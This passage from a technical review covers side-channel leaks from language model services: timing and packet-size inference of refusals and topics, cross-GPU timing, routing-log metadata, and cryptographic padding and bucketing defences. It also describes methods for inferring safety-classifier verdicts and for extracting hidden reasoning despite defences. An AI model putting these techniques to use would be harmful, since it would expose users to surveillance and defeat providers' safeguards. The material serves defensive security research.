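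This would be harder on a commercial service than in the benchmark. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, and their eavesdropper knew in advance which ten models were possible. Rewording the prompts reduced accuracy from 93% to 70%. False alarms would also be a problem if fallbacks were rare. Suppose that one response in 1,000 comes from the fallback model, and that the eavesdropper recognises it 97.7% of the time but mistakes 0.25% of other responses for it. Only about 28% of the apparent fallbacks would be real.

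Hidden reasoning could make refusals harder to detect. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), a study of information leaks from AI agents, an eavesdropper can't distinguish the reasoning phase from the answer using traffic patterns alone. A short refusal after long reasoning might therefore look like an ordinary answer.

The eavesdropper has to be on the network path, so the people most exposed are those whose internet provider, employer or government has a reason to watch them. Being flagged by mistake could harm them as much as being flagged correctly.

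### A neighbour on the same server

Language models run on processors called GPUs, and cloud companies often rent the GPUs in one machine to different customers. Each GPU has its own memory, but they also share the machine's main memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that one customer can sometimes use this shared memory to infer whether another customer's model has refused a request (*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*).

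The attack requires a victim whose model is stored partly in main memory, as operators often arrange when a model is too large for the GPU. While such a model generates text, its GPU keeps writing to main memory. The attacker, on another GPU, repeatedly reads its own data from main memory and times each read. The victim's writes slow these reads slightly, by about 6 nanoseconds on a baseline of 872 in one test. The slowdown lasts as long as the model is generating, so its duration shows the rough length of the response. The attacker never sends the model a request or sees any of its data.

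In the best-controlled tests, where Song and colleagues fixed the response lengths themselves, the rank correlation between inferred and actual lengths was about 0.99. A correlation of 1 would mean that the attacker put all the responses in the right order. When the model could stop by itself, subject to a limit of 256 tokens, the correlation was 0.71 to 0.80. The 0.99 figure covers only runs in which the attacker's software could tell where one response ended and the next began, which it did in six of nine runs with the three larger models.

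To infer refusals, the attacker sets a cut-off and counts every response below it as a refusal. The results varied widely between models.

| Victim's model | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | One, with 44 prompts | Balanced accuracy 0.955 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Three | Balanced accuracy 0.65 and 0.82; the third run failed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Three | One run at chance; two failed |
| Mistral-7B | Three | No signal, because the model rarely refused |

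The accuracy of 0.955 comes from a very small model and corresponds to two mistakes in 44 prompts, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even if the attacker correctly classified 95.5% of both refusals and answers, fewer than one in five of the responses flagged as refusals would be refusals when the model refuses one request in 100.

Mistral-7B refused only 2 of the 22 prompts meant to trigger refusals and answered the rest at full length, so there were almost no refusals to detect. Refusals would presumably be equally hard to detect in a model that explained them at length. For Llama-3.1-8B, answers took 90 to 120 seconds longer than refusals, but the attack still didn't work. In two of the three runs, the attacker's software couldn't separate the responses correctly.

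Song and colleagues also tested a production system that combined the serving software vLLM with LMCache, which stores processed prompts in main memory. The attacker couldn't even tell whether the model was active, with an AUC between 0.495 and 0.497 under four workloads, including one with 48 simultaneous requests.

This is likely because the system writes to main memory in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, with little traffic in between. In a separate test with artificial traffic, a continuous stream of 50 gigabytes per second was detectable with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.54 for short bursts at the same rate. The bursts also moved much less data overall, so the test can't show whether the pauses or the lower average traffic hid the activity.

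The attack also requires both GPUs to use the same memory controller and the memory to be busy already, although the attacker can create that load at some cost. Requests must arrive at least a couple of seconds apart. When the victim's model handled two requests at once, the software detected only two separate periods of activity across 60 requests. A large commercial service that handles many requests together is therefore a poor target. The attack is a more realistic threat to the users of a small organisation that runs its own model on rented hardware and serves one user at a time.

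A tenant who can also send requests to the victim's service may learn more from its cache of recent prompts. The attacker can time a guessed prompt directly or, in an indirect method that *Isonomy* describes, time other requests queued behind the guess. If the guess is cached, it finishes sooner and the requests behind it start earlier. In one reported attack on the serving systems vLLM and SGLang, a single burst of requests was enough, even when the service disguised the timing of the guess itself. The attacker gets only one clean attempt at each guess, because the attempt puts the guessed text into the cache. These methods reveal what somebody asked but not whether the model refused.

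### How routing records reveal sensitive topics

Administrators and accountants can read metadata in the service's records without measuring anything. One of the more revealing entries is the name of the model that answered. Many organisations use a router, software that chooses a model for each request based on its content, usually to save money by sending easy requests to a cheap model. If the organisation then turns off content logging, the records no longer include the text, but they still show which model the router chose based on it.

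The leak is most direct when the router is itself a privacy measure. Suppose that a company sends requests about health to a model on its own computers and everything else to a cloud service. This keeps the sensitive text inside the company, but anyone who can read the log can pick out the health requests by the name of the model. If S is whether a request is sensitive and M is the recorded model, M determines S, so

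I(S; M) = H(S).

The record fully reveals S. If the router makes mistakes, the record still shows the router's judgement, which an administrator may mistake for the truth.

*Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) surveyed eleven routing and cloud systems. At least six can log the model and caller for each request without logging the text. OpenRouter and LiteLLM do this by default. Every member of an OpenRouter organisation can see the model, cost and timing of every other member's requests.

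Chen also measured the leak from two routers that aim only to balance cost and quality, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001. Both choose between a strong model and a weak one. The test used about 1.7 million real requests from the public chat collections WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. Chen set each router to send half of the ordinary requests to the strong model, then checked whether sensitive requests went there more or less often.

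Logs often contain token counts, so Chen wanted to know what the routing decision reveals beyond length. For each sensitive category, the length-matched gap is

Δ = p − Σ wₖqₖ,

where p is the share of the category's requests that go to the strong model. The sum runs over ten bands of request length. In band k, wₖ is the share of the category's requests that fall there, and qₖ is the share of ordinary requests of that length that go to the strong model. A gap of −0.19 means that sensitive requests reached the strong model 19 percentage points less often than ordinary requests of similar length.

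| Category | Gap with RouteLLM, in points | Gap with notdiamond-0001, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, new prompts only | −19 | −17 |
| Self-harm, new prompts only | −19 | −3 |
| Medical | −33 | −15 |
| Sexual content | +10 | −5 |
| Violence | +7 | −5 |

The first two rows exclude prompts that appeared in Chen's exploratory data. People often paste the same prompts into chatbots, and 61% of the harassment requests in the follow-up data repeated earlier ones. With the repeats included, RouteLLM's gaps were larger, at −32 points for harassment and −24 for self-harm. The −3 for notdiamond-0001 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

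The labels for harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence came from OpenAI's moderation classifier, whose outputs are part of the LMSYS-Chat data. For these categories, Chen therefore measured how much a routing record reveals about a safety classifier's verdict, although the routers did not receive that verdict. This tests a safety signal better than the network studies do, but it covers only the verdict on the request and doesn't show whether the model answered.

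For some categories of request, an observer can infer more from the request's token count than from the routing decision. Token count alone separated harassment from ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.78, and adding the routing decision raised this by only about 0.01. The increase was larger for self-harm, at 0.05 to 0.06, and largest for medical requests, at about 0.11.

A single record is still weak evidence. Medical requests made up about 3.3% of the WildChat data, and RouteLLM sent 81% of them to the weak model, compared with half of ordinary requests. An observer who saw that a request went to the weak model would raise their estimate of the chance that it was medical from 3.3% to about 5%.

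Good answers don't always require sending sensitive requests to a different model. Chen tested the routers on exam questions with known answers, which made it possible to calculate which questions benefit from the strong model. The routers sent questions on medicine, psychology, human sexuality and law to the weak model 13 to 42 percentage points more often than other questions. A hypothetical router with perfect knowledge of which model would do better had gaps of only 1 to 11 points.

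### Inferring a person's habits from repeated requests

Administrators usually see many requests from the same person. Chen tested whether a person's first 20 records could distinguish people whose requests were at least 20% medical from people who never asked a medical question. The number of requests that RouteLLM sent to the strong model gave an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.54 for request length alone.

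Chen treats this result as exploratory. The attack missed the target of 0.75 that the study plan had set in advance. The plan also required the medical labels to have a precision of at least 0.85, but their measured precision was 0.70. A language model assigned those labels, and the reference labels used to check them came from an AI assistant, not a person. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain. Nobody has tested whether it holds for self-harm or harassment, because the LMSYS-Chat data does not identify users.

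An employer relying on scores with an AUC of 0.71 would also make many false accusations. In Chen's test, about 6% of the users frequently asked medical questions. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, about 16 of the 100 highest-scoring people in a group of 1,000 would be frequent medical askers.

An organisation can't prevent this inference by giving its accountants only monthly totals. The AUC of 0.71 came from the number of strong-model requests alone, which a bill may show. In a separate comparison, using the full list of records raised the AUC only from 0.72 to 0.74. Even a simplified estimate of each person's total cost gave an AUC of 0.65.

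A router that chooses by subject leaks much more. When Chen used a router's "health" label as the recorded decision, 20 records gave an AUC of 0.92, though this is probably too high because the same labels had helped select which messages to check. The label was also often wrong. The router gave it to 27% of opening messages that OpenAI's classifier had flagged as sexual and 24% of those flagged as harassment, compared with 3% of those that were neither flagged nor medical. Somebody who read the log could wrongly conclude that an employee was ill.

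A safety fallback routes a request to a different model when a safety classifier blocks it. If a company's log shows that the fallback model answered a request addressed to another model, an administrator who can rule out other reasons for the switch can infer that the classifier blocked the request. The administrator doesn't need the 20 records or the statistics that inferences from cost-saving routers require. Chen did not study fallbacks, but the same gateway records could expose them, and a classifier's false positive could put an employee under suspicion.

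Employees may believe that turning off content logging protects them from this kind of scrutiny. The metadata can also outlast the conversations. By default, LiteLLM never deletes its spending logs, so a data breach or subpoena could expose years of routing decisions.

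## What constant-time design and padding can guarantee

Cryptographers have two main remedies for such leaks. Constant-time design removes the secret's influence on how long a computation takes. Padding lets the computation vary, then disguises its length or duration. A provider could apply constant-time design to a safety classifier, but would need padding to disguise the length of hidden reasoning, which inherently varies.

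### Timing attacks and the constant-time rule

*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that an attacker can recover a secret key by timing the computer that uses it. Several encryption methods raise a number to a secret power. A simple program works through the bits of that power in turn and does an extra multiplication whenever a bit is 1. An attacker who already knows the first few bits can guess the next one, calculate how long that step would take for each of many messages, and subtract this from the measured times. If the guess is right, the remaining times vary less. In a test on a 1990s PC, 250 timings favoured the right guess about 88% of the time. The attacker can also easily notice a wrong guess, because later predictions no longer match the measurements.

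*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical* (Brumley and Boneh, 2003) describes how small timing differences revealed the private key of a web server running OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The attack took about two hours and roughly 1.4 million requests. The difference measured was only about 0.05% of the total computing time, and many people had assumed that a server's other activity would hide differences that small. The attack also worked from another building, through three routers.

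*Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks* (Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues, 2019) summarises the constant-time rule as requiring that no branching decision, memory access pattern or variable-latency instruction depend on a secret. A branch is a point where the program chooses between two paths, which may take different amounts of time. Memory access patterns matter because recently used data arrives faster. Variable-latency instructions matter because some processors take longer to divide or multiply certain numbers, even when the program follows the same path.

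Programmers have often tried to relax this strict rule. Billy Bob Brumley (2026) concludes in his survey *SoK* that attackers eventually exploited every relaxation. Intel, for example, allowed secret-dependent lookups within a single cache line, the small block of memory that a processor fetches at once. The CacheBleed attack later recovered keys from code that Intel had contributed to OpenSSL to defend against timing attacks.

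Code that follows the rule can still leak after compilation. Brumley describes one case in which a Microsoft compiler inserted a branch into code that had none. In another, several versions of the encryption scheme Kyber divided a secret number by a constant. The programmers expected compilers to replace the division with faster operations, but some compilers kept it, and the time it took depended on the secret.

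### How one bit of error handling can undo encryption

Vaudenay showed in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding* (2002) that a leak of one bit per request can be enough to decrypt a whole message without the key.

The attack applies to ciphers that work on fixed-size blocks, such as 8 bytes. If a message is three bytes short of a full block, the sender adds three bytes, each with the value 3. The receiver decrypts the message and checks that this padding has the right form. In the common CBC mode, the receiver combines each decrypted block with the encrypted block before it, so altering a byte of the earlier encrypted block changes the corresponding byte of the decrypted text.

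An attacker can therefore put a made-up block in front of an intercepted one, send both to the server, and vary the last byte of the made-up block until the server accepts the padding. The decrypted text then most likely ends in a 1, and the attacker can calculate the original byte. This takes 128 attempts on average, or 1,024 for a block of 8 bytes. The server discloses only whether the padding was valid.

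An obvious repair is to return the same error for every failure, but the errors must also take the same time. Version 3.0 of SSL, the predecessor of TLS, already gave the same error for bad padding and for a failed authentication check, which detects tampering. Vaudenay thought it debatable whether an attacker could still tell the two failures apart. In February 2003, Brice Canvel published a memo on intercepting passwords this way, and OpenSSL changed its code to do the authentication calculation even after the padding check had failed, so that both failures would take nearly the same time.

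Vaudenay recommended changing the order of the checks. If the receiver tests a message's authenticity first, it rejects a forged message before checking the padding, so it can't leak whether the padding was valid.

A provider that replaced its refusal categories with a single message would face the same problem as SSL, because an observer could still tell the categories apart if the refusals differed in timing or price.

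### Why text generation breaks the rule

A language model generates text in a loop. After each token, the serving software checks whether the model has produced the marker that ends its reasoning, and if not, the loop continues. That check is a branch whose outcome depends on the hidden text. A programmer can't remove it without setting the amount of reasoning in advance.

Fixing the amount of work adds much less overhead in cryptography than in language models. The program in Kocher's test processed a 256-bit exponent two bits at a time, doing two squarings for each pair of bits and one multiplication unless both bits were 0. This takes about 352 operations for a typical exponent and 384 for the worst one, so always doing the maximum would take about 9% more operations. A model that always did the maximum amount of reasoning would do many times the necessary work on easy questions.

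Blinding, the defence that Brumley and Boneh preferred, has no obvious equivalent for language models either. The server multiplies the incoming number by a random one before decrypting it, then divides the random factor out of the result. The attacker no longer knows which number the server worked on, so the timing reveals very little about the key. Brumley and Boneh estimated that blinding reduces performance by 2% to 10%. The method relies on the algebra of RSA, the encryption scheme they attacked, and nobody can randomise a prompt in the same way and then recover the correct answer.

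Cryptographic libraries also tend to treat the length of their data as public. According to Brumley, Google's BoringSSL library allows branches and memory accesses to depend on secrets when inputs have variable length. Brumley found that this exception leaks information. Both BoringSSL and OpenSSL accept private keys of irregular length, and the time they take to load a key depends on its length. With hidden reasoning, length is the main thing to hide, so even a library's strictest rules wouldn't cover it.

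Safety screening fits the constant-time rule better. A provider could run every stage of its classifier on every exchange and release the result after a fixed time, regardless of the early stages' results. An observer could then no longer tell from the timing how suspicious an unblocked exchange had looked, but the provider would lose most of the computational savings from two-stage screening.

### Rounding the length

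If the amount of reasoning has to vary, the provider can still report and act on a rounded amount. Let R be the true number of reasoning tokens, L the limit, and R′ the number that an outsider can observe. The safest choice is to pad everything to the limit:

R′ = L.

Padding all reasoning to the token limit makes the observable count constant, so an observer learns nothing from it. If a model reasons for 5,000 tokens and the limit is 32,768, full padding uses 6.6 times as many tokens. At 50 tokens per second, generating them takes 655 seconds instead of 100.

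Bucketing is a compromise. The provider fixes k values b₁ < b₂ < … < b_k and rounds up to the nearest one:

R′ = the smallest bᵢ that is at least R.

Köpf and Dürmuth (2009) developed bucketing as a defence for cryptographic software in *A Provably Secure and Efficient Countermeasure against Timing Attacks*. If an observation has k possible values, it can leak at most log₂ k bits per response. With six buckets at the powers of two from 1,024 to 32,768, a count of 5,000 tokens is rounded up to 8,192, and the leak is at most 2.6 bits.

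Padmé, a rule that Nikitin and colleagues proposed in 2019 in *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs*, rounds much less. It keeps only the leading binary digits of a length and rounds up the rest:

E = ⌊log₂ R⌋, S = ⌊log₂ E⌋ + 1, R′ = 2^(E − S) × ⌈R / 2^(E − S)⌉,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number and ⌈ ⌉ rounding up. For R = 5,000, E is 12 and S is 4, so Padmé rounds up to a multiple of 2⁸, or 256. The result is 5,120. From 1,024 to 32,768 there are 16 steps per doubling, which makes 81 possible values and a leak of at most 6.3 bits. The added length in this range is always below 6.25%.

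| Method | Observable tokens | Multiple of 5,000 | Time at 50 tokens per second | Possible values | Maximum leak per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 5,000 | 1.00 | 100 s | 32,768 | 15 bits |
| Padmé, from 1,024 | 5,120 | 1.02 | 102 s | 81 | 6.3 bits |
| Six buckets | 8,192 | 1.64 | 164 s | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Full padding | 32,768 | 6.55 | 655 s | 1 | 0 bits |

A provider can pad a response without generating extra tokens, by reporting a larger token count and delaying the answer while its processors serve other customers. Most of the burden of padding therefore falls on the customer, who waits longer and may be charged more.

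The six buckets affect short reasoning most. The answer to a simple question that needs 100 reasoning tokens would take 20 seconds instead of 2. Adding buckets at 128, 256 and 512 tokens would cut that time to under 3 seconds but raise the maximum leak from 2.6 to 3.2 bits.

### What a limit in bits guarantees

With six buckets, one response can leak at most 2.6 bits, which multiplies an attacker's chance of guessing a secret on the first attempt by at most six. That leak is small for a long secret such as a random 128-bit key, because the chance of guessing it remains negligible.

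A safety verdict is different because it may have only two values. It then contains at most one bit, so an attacker could learn it completely even if leakage is limited to 2.6 bits. Using only two buckets lowers the limit to one bit, which still guarantees no protection for a single yes-or-no verdict.

For such a verdict, where the bucket boundaries fall matters more than how many there are. Suppose a model reasons for exactly 5,000 tokens in one safety state and 6,000 in the other. Padding raises both lengths to 8,192 and hides the difference completely. Lengths of exactly 4,000 and 4,200 are much closer together, but they fall on either side of the boundary at 4,096, so a single response would reveal the state. A provider would have to know the lengths each state produces to place the boundaries well, and those lengths change with every new model.

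Wider buckets are usually safer, but not always. Browser makers have tried to stop timing attacks by giving web pages a less precise clock, but Vasilikos and colleagues proved that a coarser clock can leak more than a finer one. The same can happen with token counts. If a provider rounds up to multiples of 1,000, lengths of 1,400 and 1,600 both become 2,000, but if it rounds up to multiples of 1,500, they become 1,500 and 3,000. A provider can avoid this by merging existing buckets instead of drawing new boundaries, since merging never separates two lengths that shared a bucket.

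The average leak can be much lower than the limit of log₂ k bits. If 90% of responses fall in one of the six buckets and 2% in each of the others, a response leaks at most 0.7 bits on average. The protection is uneven, though, because the few customers whose responses fall in the rare buckets stand out.

### When the attacker can send many requests

The limit applies to each response, so the total amount that can leak grows with the number of requests. In *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing* (2019), Terauchi and Antonopoulos give a simple example in which two buckets provide no useful protection. An attacker names a position in the secret, and the system runs for a short time if the bit there is 0 and a long time if it is 1, while its visible output stays the same. Each response leaks one bit, which the limit allows, so the attacker can recover a secret of n bits in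 n requests.

Green's experiment with the byte 0xA3 has the same form. The attacker chose the task and could make the long version long enough to cross a bucket boundary. Six buckets would not have stopped the attack, and might have made each reading cleaner by removing small variations in length.

Bucketing works very well in another of Terauchi and Antonopoulos's examples. A program checks a password bit by bit and stops at the first mistake, so its running time shows how many bits were right. An attacker can find a 128-bit password in at most 128 attempts. If the program can answer only at a few fixed times, such as halfway through and at the end, correcting one more bit usually doesn't change the response time the attacker sees. The attacker has to get about half of the password right at once, which takes on the order of 2⁶⁴ guesses.

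These two examples behave differently because the attacker's input affects the timing more in one than in the other. Terauchi and Antonopoulos prove that bucketing is enough if the visible output is secure by itself and the running time doesn't depend on the attacker's input, though it may depend on the secret. In cryptography, blinding helps create this condition by keeping the attacker from knowing the number that the server works on. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, prove that if public-key encryption is secure when the attacker has no timing information, it stays secure when the attacker has it, provided the software uses both blinding and bucketing. These proofs don't carry over to language models because a prompt has a large effect on how long a model reasons.

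Predictive mitigation limits the total leak over many requests. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) shows that a component that delays a system's outputs can meet any chosen limit on leakage if the operator accepts slower service. In one version, the component predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at that time, so an observer learns something only when a prediction fails. If an output isn't ready on time, the component switches to a slower schedule from then on.

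Applied to reasoning, a service could start each account at 1,024 tokens and double the figure whenever a response exceeds it. Every later response would then report the larger figure and wait correspondingly longer. There can be at most five doublings before the limit of 32,768. Each of them happens at one of the account's M responses or never, so there are at most (M + 1)⁵ possible histories, and the total leak is at most

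5 × log₂(M + 1) bits.

For 1,000 responses, this is about 50 bits, compared with up to 2,585 bits for six ordinary buckets. An attacker who sent 1,000 requests from one account would therefore fail to read a 128-bit key.

The delay makes this hard to use. After one response of 20,000 tokens, every later answer on the account would take 655 seconds, even for trivial questions. A provider could reset the schedule each day, but every reset would allow another round of leakage. An attacker with many accounts would also get a fresh schedule on each one.

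### Why noise is weaker than rounding

Adding random delays or random numbers of tokens is simpler than rounding but protects less, because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise, as Kocher explained in 1996. In his example, an attack succeeds with 1,000 measurements when the timings have a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second raises this to 10 million. Few attackers could collect that many, but Kocher considered the margin inadequate for cryptography, and users would have to wait several extra seconds every time.

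In the example with 5,000 and 6,000 tokens, the six buckets turn both lengths into 8,192, so an attacker can't distinguish them however many times the request is repeated. This adds 3,192 tokens to the shorter one. If the provider instead added a random number of tokens between 0 and 6,384, the average addition would also be 3,192, but any total below 6,000 could only have come from the shorter reasoning. About one in six of its responses would have such a total, so an attacker with 25 responses would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

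A provider could choose the noise once for each request and reuse it whenever the same request is sent, so that an attacker couldn't average out the noise by repeating the request. But the attacker could still get new noise by changing one word.

Heavy traffic can also hide timing differences. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, found that the gap in response time between cached and uncached prompts gradually disappeared as a server received more requests per second, because requests came to spend most of their time waiting in the queue. This offers some protection, but an attacker can wait until traffic falls.

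Rounding helps much less when the length of the reasoning varies. In the earlier example of near-refusals, typical lengths were 500 and 640 tokens, and one standard deviation was a factor of 1.65. With the six buckets, the service reports 1,024 tokens for most responses in both groups, and more for about 8% of the first group and 17% of the second. A single response now reveals less than before, but an attacker can still detect the difference between 8% and 17% by collecting enough responses. A rough calculation suggests that this would take about three times as many responses as with exact counts. Bucketing might therefore hinder attempts to detect a model's leaning to refuse, but not prevent them.

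### Rounding every measure together

These guarantees hold only for the quantities that the provider rounds. If a service generates 50 tokens per second and reports 8,192 tokens, but its first text arrives after 100 seconds, an observer can still estimate from the delay that it used about 5,000. An observer could also infer this from an exact bill or an encrypted block of the original size. The provider therefore has to round the token count, the delay, the price and the block size together.

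It also has to use the same boundaries for all of them. Six buckets have five boundaries, so if the provider rounds the token count with one set of six buckets and the price with a different set, the ten boundaries together can divide the range into 11 intervals. A customer who sees both figures could learn up to 3.5 bits instead of 2.6.

The price is the easiest of these to round, because the provider can calculate it from the rounded token count. The provider then has to either charge for tokens the model never generated or lower the rate. Any other figure that depends on usage, such as an account's remaining allowance, must also be calculated from the rounded count.

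Response time is harder to pad because the model's speed varies. To match 8,192 tokens at 50 tokens per second, the service would hold back the text until 164 seconds had passed. If the model slowed to 30 tokens per second on a busy day, 8,000 tokens of reasoning would take 267 seconds and miss that deadline. The late answer would show that the reasoning was near the top of its bucket. The provider could plan for the slower speed, but every answer in the bucket would then take 273 seconds, even if it was ready much earlier.

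The service also has to delay the whole answer, not just its beginning, or the first text will arrive in a telltale burst. Yan and Zhang avoid this in Mirage, a system for hiding whether a prompt was in the cache, by delaying every piece of text by the same amount:

eᵢ = aᵢ + Δ,

where aᵢ is the time at which piece i is ready, eᵢ is the time at which the customer receives it, and Δ is the delay. Mirage does not try to hide token counts, but a service that rounds the length of hidden reasoning could use the same method.

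Holding back finished text does not hide the end of the computation from everyone. Kocher warned that a computer's responsiveness or power use may change when the real work stops, even if a timer delays the result, and another tenant on the same hardware might notice the change. To hide it, the processor would have to keep doing dummy work until the deadline. The provider would then pay for computation during the whole period, and users would still wait longer.

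The service needs to pad the reasoning text before encrypting it, so that all encrypted blocks in a bucket have the same size in bytes. The same number of tokens can take up different numbers of bytes, so that size must fit the longest text in the bucket. When a customer sends a block back, the service should again follow Vaudenay's advice and confirm that the block is authentic before it examines and removes the padding. Otherwise, the padding could help an attacker read the reasoning.

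## Defences measured on language model services

Researchers have tested padding and related defences on commercial services and on models they ran themselves. Most tests concern an eavesdropper trying to learn a conversation's topic, because providers have done the most to fix that leak. The results depend a good deal on the attacker. A defence that confuses a classifier trained on ordinary traffic may do much less against an adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and changes method to suit it.

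### Padding, batching and dummy packets

McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tested three defences against their attack, which identifies conversations about money laundering from encrypted traffic. Random padding adds a string of random length to each piece of streamed text, batching sends several tokens together, and packet injection adds dummy packets at random intervals. They measured the attack's success by average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Guessing would score about 50%.

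| Defence | Service | Average precision without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini on Azure | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching five tokens | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | GPT-4o mini from OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% |

To test padding, the researchers recorded traffic from Azure with padding switched on and off. To test batching and injection, they altered recordings of real traffic. They appear to have retrained the classifier on the defended traffic, so the attacker could adapt to some extent.

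McDonald and Bar Or chose GPT-4o mini as a hard case because it was very vulnerable and the defences helped it less than they helped other models. On most models they tried, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. But services that already sent large batches were not always safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, and the attack's projected precision was still 100% at a recall of 5%. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, which sent about 55 at a time, that precision was 0.4%.

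Packet injection typically doubles or triples the traffic, but it doesn't delay the text. When the attacker used only packet sizes, injection cut the attacker's average precision from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but did not lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the attacker used only timing, the reduction was at most 8 percentage points.

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, despite the score of 92.9% with padding. The main experiment, where the same model scored 93.4% without padding, gives this view some support. If one conversation in about 10,000 concerned money laundering, projected precision at that score was 100% at a recall of 5% but only 2.3% at a recall of 10%. An eavesdropper who wanted to catch a tenth of the target conversations would therefore get mostly false alarms. McDonald and Bar Or do not give the same projection for padded traffic. An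 eavesdropper who already suspects a few people would have far less ordinary traffic to search through, so the padding would protect those people less.

Stronger padding gives better protection but adds more data. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) tests an eavesdropper who tries to tell which of 50 health questions a user asked from the number of tokens that arrive together, which varies under speculative decoding. Padding the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes cut the attacker's accuracy to 2%, the same as random guessing, but multiplied the amount of text sent by 230.

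That multiple overstates how much padding would increase traffic on a commercial service, because it leaves out the fixed data sent with each piece of text. It implies an average of about 4.5 bytes of text per packet. *NetEcho* reports that the fixed data on DeepSeek's API comes to about 264 bytes. With that included, padding the text from 4.5 to 1,024 bytes would make each piece about 4.8 times as large.

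In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, random padding of up to 48 bytes reduced the attack's accuracy to nearly that of guessing for two of the three kinds of speculative decoding. For the third, accuracy fell from 100% to 27% on one set of questions and 34% on another. This padding made the text five to eight times as large. Sending the output of 20 decoding rounds together reduced accuracy from 65% to 9%, from 49% to 11% and from 100% to 52%, but the user waits 20 times as long between pieces of text.

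Padding packet sizes, even perfectly, would not hide packet timing. Pouryousef and colleagues tried to identify which of ten kinds of task a group of cooperating AI agents was working on. Their classifier had a balanced accuracy of about 86% with all the traffic data and 54% to 59% without any size information, compared with 10% for guessing. They also found that changing the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, reduced accuracy at recognising the model from 93% to between 75% and 89%. However, they had trained their classifier on traffic at a fixed temperature, and an attacker who trained on several temperatures might do better.

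These defences do little to hide the total length of a response, which matters most for detecting refusals. If a service added up to 48 random bytes to each token, and a token averaged 4.5 bytes, a 40-token refusal would come to about 1,140 bytes (standard deviation 88) and a 400-token answer to about 11,400 bytes (standard deviation 277). An eavesdropper could still tell them apart, even if the service also sent tokens in batches of five. Microsoft advises worried users to consider services that don't stream, but these also reveal the total size and time.

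### Padding in current APIs

Cloudflare began padding the responses of its Workers AI service in March 2024, soon after Weiss and colleagues told the company about their attack. Each piece of streamed text now comes with an extra field, "p", that holds a string of random length. In June 2025, McDonald and Bar Or notified 28 providers of their own attack. OpenAI and xAI deployed defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or never replied.

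Mistral also calls its field "p", while OpenAI and Azure call theirs "obfuscation". According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a reference page for its Java library, the API includes the padding by default, which adds a small overhead. Customers who trust the network between their software and OpenAI can turn it off to save bandwidth. The people who use a customer's app do not make that choice and may not know about it.

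Padding added by the provider also protects only part of the route. In a typical app, the provider sends text to the developer's server, which removes the padding and passes the text on to the user. If the server forwards one token at a time, an eavesdropper near the user sees the same pattern as if the provider had added no padding. *NetEcho* reports how well an attacker could identify a conversation's topic in such apps, with ten possible medical topics and ten legal ones.

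| Connection | Defence | Medical topics | Legal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's API | Batches of one to three tokens | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o's API | Batches of about two tokens | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on GPT-4o | Batching between OpenAI and the developer only | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot built on an open-weight model | Simulated padding before the developer's server only | 91.6% | 89.6% |

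Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The attacker trained on thousands of conversations with the same app, all built from structured medical and legal data, so accuracy on more varied conversations would probably be lower. The GPT-4o figures seem to predate OpenAI's padding, since *NetEcho* treats that API as unpadded. The two GPT-4o rows still show that batching made the API harder to attack and that the developer's server undid most of the benefit.

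Of the seven arrangements in the survey, only the chatbots that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves had full protection. Their servers group and pad the text so that an eavesdropper sees only packets of several thousand bytes. These companies control both the server and the software that displays the text, so they can change the format freely. A developer who uses a standard framework has to modify both ends, and *NetEcho* found no support for padding in popular frameworks.

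### Removing or changing the reasoning-token count

Padding network traffic does not hide the reasoning-token count from a paying customer, who sees it directly. The provider would have to remove the count or report a different one. The only direct test of this kind of defence concerns an attacker who tries to recover the hidden reasoning itself. That attacker uses the count to check whether a recovered text is complete, not to infer a safety decision. A complete copy should roughly match the count in length.

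In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested defences on three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM. They could read these models' full reasoning and so check what the attack recovered. An attempt counted as a success if the recovered text was within 10% of the right length and at least 90% of its tokens matched. Each model answered 100 questions, and the table gives the average success rate across the three models.

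| What the service reported or changed | Original attack | Attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the exact count | 46.0% | – |
| Removed the reasoning-token count | 14.7% | 30.3% |
| Removed all usage data | 12.0–15.0% | Not tested |
| Changed the count by up to 10% | 17.0% | Not tested |
| Changed the count by 10–20% | 15.7% | Not tested |
| Changed the count by 20–30% | 13.0% | Not tested |
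| Told the model not to reveal its reasoning | 5.0% | 9.7% |

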